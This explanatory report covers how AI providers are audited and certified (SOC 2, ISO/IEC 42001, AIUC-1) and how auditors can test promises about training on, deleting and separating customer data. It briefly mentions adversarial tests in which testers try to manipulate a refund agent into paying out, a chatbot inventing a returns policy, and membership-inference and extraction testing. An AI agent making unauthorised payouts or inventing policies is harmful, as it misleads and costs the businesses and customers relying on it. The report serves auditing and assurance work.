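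If the provider has specified nothing about accuracy, a clean report is easier to defend but less useful to customers. A provider that promises only to answer every message within five seconds could get a clean processing-integrity report for a chatbot that is often wrong. There may be no suitable criteria for some qualities, such as whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful, regardless of whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

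### What the 2027 criteria would change

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Unless a provider adopts the new criteria early, they would apply only to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, so a report covering the calendar year 2028 would probably not appear until early 2029. The AICPA's joint certification with AIUC could be available much sooner. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, its full launch is expected in early 2027.

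Umesh lists seven AI topics among the draft's new points of focus. For each topic, the table adds an invented example of a control the chatbot provider could show its assessor.

| Topic in the draft | Possible control |
|---|---|
| AI governance | A named manager approves each new use of the model |
| Model monitoring | Software scores the model every week |
| Prompt manipulation | Staff try a set of known tricks on each new version |
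| Data poisoning | Staff check the source of new training data and search it for signs of tampering |
| Disclosure of AI output | A notice tells customers that software wrote the reply |
| Training data | A register shows where each dataset came from and who approved it |
| Automated decisions | A person reviews any refund that the chatbot refuses |

Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, because the company and its assessor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself. Under the draft, a provider could therefore have no control against prompt manipulation and still get a clean opinion. That might be reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions about a public catalogue, but it would be hard to defend for one that can issue refunds.

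The assessor would have a list of AI topics to raise, and the provider would need an answer to each. The AICPA's last revision, in 2022, shows how this can work. It changed the points of focus but left the criteria alone (EY, 2022). Wolf & Company nevertheless wrote that the revised points "introduce new control requirements". This overstates the points' formal status, but a provider whose assessor reads them this way will probably add the controls.

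The new draft goes further than the 2022 revision because it also changes the criteria. It would merge overlapping criteria, drop some no longer needed and add requirements where the AICPA thinks companies should do more. KPMG expects criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. But the AI topics are in the weaker part of the draft. Anyone who wants more could ask for a full criterion on model monitoring during the comment period. The argument against this is that SOC 2 also covers companies that use no AI, and each would have to explain why the criterion didn't apply.

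A point of focus on monitoring also wouldn't settle how much monitoring is enough. One provider might run 500 questions every week and another might run 20 once a year, and their assessors would need to understand models to judge whether each approach suited the risk. KPMG lists the assessor team's competence among the things to consider when a SOC examination involves AI. A team that has only ever tested account logs might not recognise a weak attempt to manipulate a chatbot.

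### Cheap reports and templates

Better criteria don't help if the assessor does little testing. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors selling help with SOC reports, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours. The software can be useful for tasks such as collecting evidence directly from a company's systems, so staff don't have to send dozens of screenshots.

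Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small, that sign them, and their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Suppose a firm with ten examiners signs 2,000 reports a year and each examiner works 1,800 hours. That leaves nine hours per report, which wouldn't be enough to test the chatbot provider's three controls properly, let alone the others.

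Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, says that any five reports from a cheap firm are the same apart from the client's logo. Rushed assessors may rely too much on inquiry, taking the company's word for things they should have checked. The critics quoted in the article mostly work for firms that compete with the cheap ones, so they have an interest in criticizing them. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

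A template is a particular problem for an AI provider because one written for ordinary software companies could cover passwords, backups and staff training without mentioning AI models. The working group's chair, Sean Linton, suggests asking whether a report's controls reflect the industry's risks and whether the tests suit the controls.

### The accusations against Delve

The best-documented case is Delve, the compliance startup accused of fabricating evidence. An anonymous customer, deepdelver (2026), compared notes with people at other customers and published an account, *Delve*. According to this account, the company's "best offer" for SOC 2 was $15,000, but once the customer seriously considered a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the customer's systems.

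The customer says Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three ready-made security incidents and a list of ten standard risks, all of which the customer could simply accept. A public page presented the company as secure before the company had done any of the work. It listed, for example, a data recovery exercise that never took place.

The most serious accusation is that Delve wrote the assessors' tests and conclusions before any independent review. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's finding that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes the accusations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of a common control, but would explain identical risk assessments at companies with different systems much less well.

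The accusers are anonymous and clearly angry, and one customer's experience wouldn't prove much about hundreds of others. The leaked reports are better evidence, because other people can compare them. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x have announced they are moving to rival platforms. Delve has left Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed it, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

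### How the AICPA has responded

In an AICPA peer review, usually held every three years, outside accountants check an accounting firm's work by examining a sample of its engagements. But a reviewer who examines only one of the firm's SOC 2 files can't tell that it matches 50 others.

The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (May 2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor for peer reviewers to consider. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, when a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with those from earlier years.

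If a firm uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients instead of tailoring them to each one, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they fall materially short of professional standards. The firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report and may have to change its quality management or let an outsider review completed engagements.

The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early, starting on 1 June 2026, and to offer help with choosing engagements and reaching conclusions. In some cases, a specialist examines the same engagement to check whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion. The AICPA is exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge of quality, but customers who don't read reports may not look closely at badges.

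Comparing five reports is a sensible way to find the kind of copying that Delve's accusers describe. But the comparison happens after customers have relied on the reports, and the ten-examiner firm could sign 6,000 of them between reviews. Peer review covers accounting firms but not the software vendors that send them clients.

A provider choosing an assessor can ask to see the firm's peer review results and ask how it selects samples. A customer who receives the chatbot provider's report can check how the assessor tested model changes. If the report describes only questions put to management, the customer has little more than the provider's word.

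## Certificates for AI management systems and AI agents

An AI provider whose customers want more than a SOC 2 report can get a certificate specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work as a whole. AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent, and part of the evidence comes from testing how the agent responds to attacks.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run some part of its work. For food safety, a restaurant might have a person in charge of hygiene, a rule about fridge temperatures, a daily log and a meeting whenever a customer falls ill. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires a similar system for AI. It applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, so a bank that only buys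 chatbots could be certified too.

A chatbot provider that wants the certificate has to:

1. decide which products and teams the system covers;
2. have senior management approve an AI policy and put named people in charge;
3. assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them and set objectives;
4. assess separately how its AI could affect individuals and society;
5. train its staff, carry out its plans and keep records;
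6. measure the results, audit itself and have management review the findings;
7. correct failures and look for their causes.

The standard also has an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, event logs, suppliers and ways for staff to report concerns. The provider compares its plans with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and explains why it included or excluded each one. A provider that rents its model might exclude a control on acquiring training data, because it doesn't train anything. A customer can learn more from this statement than from the certificate, so it is worth asking for.

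The certifier then audits the provider in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reviews the management system's documents and design. In Stage 2, the auditor checks whether the system works in practice. For example, the auditor might pick three recent model releases and ask for the risk assessment behind each. If one is missing, the auditor records a "nonconformity". The provider must fix a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan to fix it.

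The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns every year for a smaller "surveillance" audit. According to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the certifier LRQA agrees with the client in advance when each visit will take place and which parts of the business it will cover. An online guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), says that each surveillance audit tests roughly a third of the system, with a full examination again at renewal. If that is typical, two surveillance audits cover about two thirds of the system, and the auditor may not look at the rest for three years. A SOC 2 assessor, by contrast, tests the controls again for every report.

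### Who checks the certifier

ISO doesn't certify anyone, and nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 stops an unqualified firm from issuing its own certificates for the standard. Customers therefore look for accreditation, which means that a recognised national body has examined the certifier. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Accounting firms can also apply. Schellman told Accounting Today, in *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, that it "had to get accredited" to support clients that were investing in AI. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports that another firm, Aprio, followed in July 2026.

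India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the form it uses for the first part of this check. On this form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the certifier notes where its procedures meet each rule, and NABCB's assessors mark the answer yes or no. Most of the rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The rest come from ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems.

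ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. During an audit, a certifier may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Without these rules, a certifier could end up auditing a risk process that it had helped a chatbot provider design.

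The rules on competence are more flexible. Every auditor on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the team can divide up the technical aspects of the client's work. A team examining a bank's fraud detection model might include one auditor who understands that kind of model and another who mainly knows management systems. If there are signs that an AI system has seriously harmed people, the team as a whole must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. The people who review the audit and decide on the certificate also need the relevant knowledge, which should make it harder for a manager who lacks it to approve a weak audit.

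A certifier also needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The insurance covers damage from certification failures and, according to NABCB's form, is not product liability insurance. A customer who receives ruinous advice from a certified chatbot therefore can't treat the certifier's insurance as a guarantee of the answer.

### How a bad chatbot can have a good certificate

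Suppose the provider's objective is for its chatbot to answer 70% of questions correctly. It has assessed the risk of wrong answers as moderate, partly because customers can always phone. Its staff check 1,000 answers a month and find 720 correct. Management reviews the figures every quarter and is satisfied.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum accuracy. The provider has a policy, a risk assessment, an objective, measurements and a management review, so it may well have everything the certifier is looking for, even though most shops would consider a chatbot that gets 28% of answers wrong to be terrible. An auditor could ask whether the 70% objective is consistent with the provider's own AI policy, particularly if the policy promises "reliable answers", but the standard contains no figure to replace it.

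The provider could miss its objective and still keep the certificate. If accuracy fell to 55% in March, staff might record the failure, trace it to out-of-date product information and schedule a correction for June. That would meet the standard's requirement to respond to failures. The provider would be at greater risk of losing the certificate if nobody had checked any answers since Christmas, even if the chatbot was excellent.

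A certificate for an AI management system is evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and that the company has a way of noticing problems. A startup with a capable model but no procedures may lack both. The certificate gives little evidence about whether the AI's next answer will be right.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is the standard of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that combines a standard, audits and insurance. In July 2026 AIUC sent the standard's full text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That version has 51 active requirements in six domains, and six of the requirements call for testing by an outside party.

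| Domain | Requirements | Example | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another | None |
| Security | 10 | Control who can change the agent | Attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful answers | Harmful answers; off-topic answers; other risks specific to the agent |
| Reliability | 4 | Reduce made-up answers | Made-up answers; misuse of tools |
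| Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for when the agent fails | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons | None |

A provider can meet many of the other 45 requirements with documents, such as a plan that names who calls the customer after a serious mistake. For others, it has to show how it set up the agent or produce logs. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says the auditor reviews the live product's code, configuration and logs.

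The tests matter most for risks like the furniture shop's false refund, which none of its three SOC 2 reports covered. In a similar example from AIUC, the provider shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its refunds have a limit and that the system records each one. A tester then tries to make the agent pay out when it shouldn't. The test for made-up answers could also catch the agent inventing a 60-day returns policy, if the testers know the shop's real policy.

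The six requirements call for tests at least every three months but do not specify how many attacks may succeed. A customer therefore needs the test results as well as the certificate.

The Society domain of AIUC-1 is weaker than its name suggests because its main evidence is the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is understandable, since a small company that rents a model can't easily run weapons tests on it. But if the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, the audit would probably miss it too.

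Not every AIUC-1 requirement applies to every agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that an internal agent with little access to data has fewer controls to meet than one that talks to the public and handles sensitive data. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the provider decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify.

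### From gap assessment to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the provider's arrangements with the standard. It then helps the provider close the gaps, for example by updating policies and making technical changes, and runs the tests. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. In Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor starts earlier, defining the scope and collecting evidence before the tests. The auditor issues the audit report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

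A certifier that helped an ISO/IEC 42001 client in this way would break ISO/IEC 42006, but that standard doesn't apply to AIUC when it certifies agents. The help may well make agents safer, because AIUC's staff know what the tests will cover. But AIUC then tests safeguards it has advised on and decides whether to issue the certificate.

AIUC also decides who may audit. Schellman was the first firm it accredited, and BSI audits operational controls under the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November, after a provisional period. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, accreditation comes from a body that neither wrote the standard nor issues the certificates.

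The certificate is valid for 12 months. Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent, confirms in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate stays valid only if technical testing continues at least every three months. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) found no published procedure for a failed quarterly test and no stated grace period. Mindgard sells testing for AI systems, so it benefits if providers worry about this, but customers have reason to worry too. If an agent fails a test in April and the provider fixes it in June, the customer might want to stop it from issuing refunds in May.

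### What a published certification reveals

Fieldguide, an audit software company, announced its AIUC-1 certification in May 2026. Fieldguide (2026) names Schellman as the auditor and lists four things AIUC-1 verifies: data protection, limits on what the agents may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. The list is a reasonable outline of the subject matter, but Fieldguide also presents the certification as validating that the agents "operate safely" in its customers' work. AIUC is more careful, telling the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

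A customer evaluating Fieldguide would want to know which agents and model versions the testers attacked, how often the attacks worked and what Fieldguide changed afterwards. A list of four areas doesn't include these details, so the customer would need to look for them in the audit report and test results, which Sensiba says a certified company receives with its certificate. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman representative, mention a 100-page audit report.

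Public registers give even less information. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a company that sells sales-coaching software to insurers, banks and health companies. The listing names the standard, AIUC-1, and its version, gives the date 21 July 2025 and describes the standard in general terms. It doesn't include test results or the date of the latest quarterly test. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, so a customer who found this entry in late 2026 would have to ask whether Alpharun had renewed.

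Announcements also tend to advertise a "first". Fieldguide is the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to get the certificate, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports in November that BlackLine is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get it. With categories this narrow, many more companies will be first in theirs, which is little indication of how well their agents did in the tests.

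### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

The AICPA and AIUC announced their joint offering in October 2026. Bramwell reports that they described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to Desai, whose firm Schellman does this kind of work, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests.

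The two halves complement each other because each covers something the other mostly leaves out. The table lists what each contributes, assuming both keep their existing rules.

| | SOC 2 examination | AIUC-1 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The provider's controls over security and any other categories it chooses | One or more identified agents and the controls around them |
| Criteria | Trust Services Criteria | AIUC-1 |
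| Main evidence | Samples of records, system settings and observation | Documents, settings and logs, plus attacks on the agent |
| Who signs | A licensed accounting firm signs the opinion | An accredited auditor issues the audit report, and AIUC issues the certificate |
| Time covered | A past date or period | 12 months from issue, with tests at least every three months |

The reader should therefore expect at least two documents, a SOC 2 report and a certificate, and has to ask for the AIUC-1 audit report as a third. Their findings could differ. For example, a provider might get the AIUC-1 certificate for its support agent while its SOC 2 report has a qualified opinion because former employees kept their access. Both documents may be correct, but a customer who sees only the certificate won't learn about the access problem.

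A single opinion would be possible in principle, since accountants can already add outside criteria to a SOC 2 examination, as some do with HITRUST's. But the accounting firm would then have to take responsibility for its conclusions about the agent, including those based on tests that AIUC ran. It would need to understand the tests well enough to judge them, and it would share the blame if they turned out to be poor. The large firms are reluctant to vouch for a model's behaviour, so the people who have to sign would more readily accept two documents than one.

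The two halves may also differ in scope and dates, as SOC 2 reports from different suppliers can, so a customer should compare the scope and dates of each half before treating them as one review.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC has a commercial reason to want many companies certified, and a lenient test would let more of them pass.

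AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC suffers if certified agents cause losses. The podcast notes describe the tester as having "skin in the game". Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, so the comparison with 2008 isn't exact.

The strength of this reply depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard, AIUC, which isn't a licensed insurer, designs and prices the cover and earns commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Suppose, hypothetically, that AIUC arranges a policy with a $100,000 premium and keeps 15%. If the agent then causes an insured loss of $2 million, the partner pays it and AIUC still has its $15,000. AIUC might lose a bonus for low claims, and the partner might end the arrangement after several such losses. These risks give AIUC a real incentive, but a much weaker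 one than having to pay the claim would.

The incentive is also missing when a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, which is a separate product. And it applies only to losses the policy covers. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice and none of them makes a claim, a lenient test costs AIUC nothing.

The AICPA also has more than one role, since it writes the SOC 2 criteria and runs the peer reviews of the firms that use them. But it doesn't test the companies, sign the reports or insure the results. AIUC could move closer to this separation of roles by letting an outside body accredit its auditors and letting other laboratories run the tests. It could also publish how often certified agents fail the quarterly tests and how their insurance claims compare with those of other agents, which would help show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

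AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns in its submission that relying on only a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning currently applies to AIUC-1. If its tests have a blind spot, every agent that passes them may share the same weakness.

### Other schemes

HITRUST has requirements for AI security too. Under its scoring method, an assessor checks whether the company has a procedure for each requirement and has carried it out, using samples where possible. One suggested test is to inspect the record of an evaluation and confirm that the company made the changes the evaluation called for.

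The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls matrix has instructions for auditing model developers as well as customers. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors to check technical safeguards, such as measures against bias and records of consent for data.

| Scheme | What it covers | Outside tests of the AI's behaviour | Who oversees the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
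| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Not required | National accreditation bodies |
| AIUC-1 | Particular AI agents | At least every three months | AIUC |
| HITRUST AI security | Security controls for AI systems | Mainly procedures, records and samples | HITRUST |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI controls matrix | Controls for each company in the supply chain | Mainly safeguards and records | Depends on how the company uses the matrix |

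Evidence from one scheme can also be used in another. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines suggest that auditors review a developer's existing SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports where these apply, which saves the developer from proving the same thing twice. But several certificates may give a customer less independent evidence than they seem to, because two of them could rest on the same access logs.

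## Checking promises about customer data and training data

Businesses that send conversations to an AI provider usually care about four promises: that the provider won't train its models on the conversations, that it will delete them after a stated time, that no other customer can reach them, and that it obtained its training data lawfully. A SOC 2 report that includes confidentiality or privacy can cover part of this. The assessor judges the provider's controls against the exact wording of each promise.

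### What "no training" means in the contract

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content", meaning what business customers send and the model's replies. OpenAI promises its business customers, "We do not train our models on your data by default". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a July 2026 version in which OpenAI limits the promise for its API (which lets other software use its models) to data from after 1 March 2023.

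OpenAI's "by default" allows for customers who opt in to training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* similarly let it train on the data of a customer that switches on "Development Partner Mode", so one administrator could allow training on a whole company's data. Anthropic may also fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) on a customer's data, but only for that customer's use.

Anthropic may use any feedback that a business customer gives about the service, but it isn't clear whether a conversation attached to a complaint counts as feedback. Under the consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, Anthropic trains on material that users give feedback about and on material flagged for safety review, even if users opt out. If a shop's staff use personal accounts for work, the business promise doesn't cover those conversations.

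An assessor needs a claim that specifies the accounts, period and exceptions, such as "no conversation from a business account entered a training run between January and June, unless the customer had opted in or sent it to us as feedback".

### Following a conversation towards a training run

For a chatbot provider that trains its own model, the assessor could gather five kinds of evidence:

1. **Data-flow maps.** Engineers draw every place where the provider stores or copies conversations. The assessor compares the drawing with the actual storage accounts, since people forget about old copies.
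2. **Pipeline settings.** The pipeline is the software that collects and prepares training data. The assessor checks that it can't read the store of business conversations and that nobody changed this setting during the period.
3. **Access logs.** These show which people and programs opened the store. A researcher who exported 50,000 conversations in April would have to explain where they went.
4. **Training-run inputs.** The assessor gets a list of training runs from the computing bills, because researchers might leave small experiments off their own list. For a sample of runs, the assessor traces the input files back to their sources.
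5. **Exceptions.** The assessor picks conversations that went to abuse review or arrived as feedback and follows them. Staff may have copied some into a set of examples for training a safety filter, which is also a model.

A company may train on customer data after the report covering that data has come out. For example, a conversation copied into a researcher's folder in May could be used in a training run in October, long after the report for January to June. The assessor can still check whether anyone copied the conversation into the folder in May.

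### Why "never" is hard to support

It is harder to check that business conversations never entered training than to check that a control ran every week for six months. The weekly control should have left 26 records, and the assessor can inspect all of them. The claim about training covers every route by which conversations could have reached the training data, including undocumented ones.

Sampling doesn't help much either. If staff moved 2,000 files into training storage and one contained business conversations, an assessor who inspected 40 files at random would miss it 98% of the time. One failure in 2,000 might be acceptable for an ordinary control, but a single failure breaks a promise that something never happens.

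The practical solution is for the auditor to give an opinion on the controls that keep conversations out of training. This is useful evidence, particularly if software blocks conversations from entering the training data so that staff don't have to remember a rule, but it doesn't prove that none ever got in.

### Planting marker records

A more direct test uses a marker, an invented record that exists nowhere else. The furniture shop could send the chatbot a complaint from a fictitious customer with a very strange name. Months later, the assessor searches the training files for that name. If it appears, business data has entered the training files, and the file's history may show how.

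This kind of search is possible even for large collections of text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) indexed all the training data of OLMo 2, an openly published family of models, to make any sequence of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) searchable. The assessor should run or watch the search, and should first confirm that it finds a record known to be in the files.

A court dispute shows why the assessor shouldn't just accept an engineer's word about what a provider can search. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In July 2026 they accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. This is one side's accusation, but an assessor would also depend on the provider to disclose such tools.

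If the provider won't let the assessor inspect its training files, the assessor can test the model for the marker. The shop picks one of 1,000 possible order numbers at random and puts it in the fake complaint. The assessor then checks to which of the 1,000 numbers the model assigns the highest probability as the completion of the complaint. A model that never trained on the complaint would rank the right number first only about once in 1,000 tries, so ranking it first is strong evidence that the model trained on the complaint.

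### Guessing from the model's output

Membership inference can test real records, not just planted ones. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to other text, so the test scores each record by the probability the model assigns to it. Researchers usually measure such tests by AUC, the chance that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

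Recent results are poor. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the best averaged only 0.68. One of the two best methods, also one of the simplest, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. That method averaged 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.67 on data from the last stage, which included chatbot conversations. The tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which a provider may not show to customers.

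One possible explanation was that researchers had been using tests that needed little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more than 4,000 models on different parts of a dataset, to compare models that had trained on a record with models that had not. Even with 128 of these comparison models for each test, which no one would train at frontier scale for an assurance report, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

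Training on a record repeatedly makes it easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. A customer's standard greeting, which appears in thousands of conversations, may therefore be easier to detect than the one conversation containing a trade secret.

An AUC of 0.68 is of little use for judging a single record. If the scores for used and unused records follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused records correctly flags only about 16% of used ones. Groups of records are easier to judge because weak signals add up across them, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift towards testing whole datasets for this reason. On the same assumptions, comparing 100 used conversations with 100 unused ones would nearly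 always reveal a difference.

But the two groups have to be alike. *Excess Separability* (2026) attributes much of the success reported for these tests to the way researchers built their test sets. When one set was older than the other, a program could tell them apart without querying the model. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched sets could shift the AUC by up to 0.42. If the shop compared its 2024 conversations with its 2026 ones, the test might only detect a change in its products, such as the addition of garden chairs. It would do better to write 200 test conversations, send a random half to the provider and withhold the rest.

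A negative result proves much less than a positive one. The provider may have filtered out strange names, trained on summaries of the conversations or used them in a model it hasn't released. It may also have used only a small share of them. If it trained on 1% of conversations, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 markers was among them. The shop would need about 300 markers for a 95% chance that at least one went in, and the test would still miss it if the model hadn't memorized it. Finding nothing in a search of the training files is better evidence, provided the assessor knows where all the files are.

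### What survives deletion

The stated retention time depends on the product and, for some products, on the customer's settings.

| Service | How long the provider keeps conversations | Notable exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 30 days in its logs | Legal duties |
| OpenAI's API with "zero data retention" | Not after it has processed the request | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
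| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the customer deletes them, or for a period it sets; deleted chats go within 30 days | Legal duties |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for business customers | 30 days | Legal duties |

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that, under its service-specific terms, Anthropic may keep conversations with designated models for safety reviews even if it had agreed with the customer to keep nothing. A customer that negotiated zero retention for an older model should check whether that agreement still applies before switching to a new one.

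OpenAI is testing a system meant to avoid this trade-off. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for misuse across related conversations, while staff see only the type and severity of an alert. An assessor could test whether staff can access the conversations and ask how long OpenAI keeps the alerts.

A basic test of deletion is easy, but finding other copies of the deleted data is harder. For the basic test, the assessor creates some conversations, deletes them, waits 31 days and searches for them, then runs the same search for a sample of real deletion requests.

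**Backups** often last longer than the original data. If a customer deletes a chat on 1 March and the provider clears it from the main system on 31 March, a backup made on 30 March and kept for 60 days will hold the chat until 29 May. Restoring that backup in April would bring the chat back unless the provider repeated the deletion afterwards. Anthropic's commercial terms allow for backup copies and require them to be kept confidential, but set no date for their removal.

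**Derived data** includes summaries, search indexes and safety labels that software produces from a conversation. Anthropic's definition of customer content covers inputs and outputs, but whether it also covers an index built from them is debatable. An assessor can ask the provider to list what it derives from a conversation, then have a test conversation deleted and check what remains.

**Fine-tuned models** are the most difficult case because deleting the training files doesn't remove their influence from the model. If the model belongs to one customer, the provider can delete the model too, and the assessor can check that it did. If the provider mixed several customers' data in one model, honouring one deletion request could mean retraining the model.

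### When a court stops deletion

A legal hold, which is a duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit, can suddenly override a promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, in the publishers' case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to remove. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

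OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order to preserve data affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with such an agreement. OpenAI had no stored data to preserve for the last group, which is a good argument for zero retention if a customer can get it.

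The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the judge approved the deal on 9 October 2025 and ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to preserve data from selected accounts. In late October OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, from April to September 2025, which could therefore still include chats that users had deleted in the spring.

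OpenAI hadn't broken its promise, because it had promised to delete data "unless we are legally required to retain" it. For the same reason, a provider in this position could get a clean Type 2 report for January to June 2025 even though deletion had stopped for many customers in the last seven weeks of that period. A careful assessor would check that the system description mentions the legal hold. The assessor could also check who can open the preserved data and whether the provider deletes it once the hold ends.

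### Keeping customers apart

OpenAI promises that custom models "are yours alone to use and are not shared with anyone else". But most of the separation between customers depends on ordinary software that checks whose data it is fetching. Linford & Co's description of SOC 2 testing includes the segregation of client data, and the firm advises auditors to assume that customers have uploaded sensitive material, such as medical records, unless a control prevents it.

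The assessor can open two test accounts, put a marker in the first and try to retrieve it from the second. The test should cover uploaded documents, search indexes, saved chat history and any cache (temporary storage that speeds up responses to similar requests). The assessor can also try changing the customer number in a request, and check whether the provider repeats such tests after updates. Incident records matter too, because a test on two accounts can't rule out a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the service at once.

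Training can also undermine this separation. If a provider trains a shared model on the furniture shop's conversations, a rival shop might get the model to repeat some of them without access to the first shop's files. A membership test is a poor guide to this risk. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a record and how easily they could extract it, so the assessor would have to test extraction separately.

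### Where the training data came from

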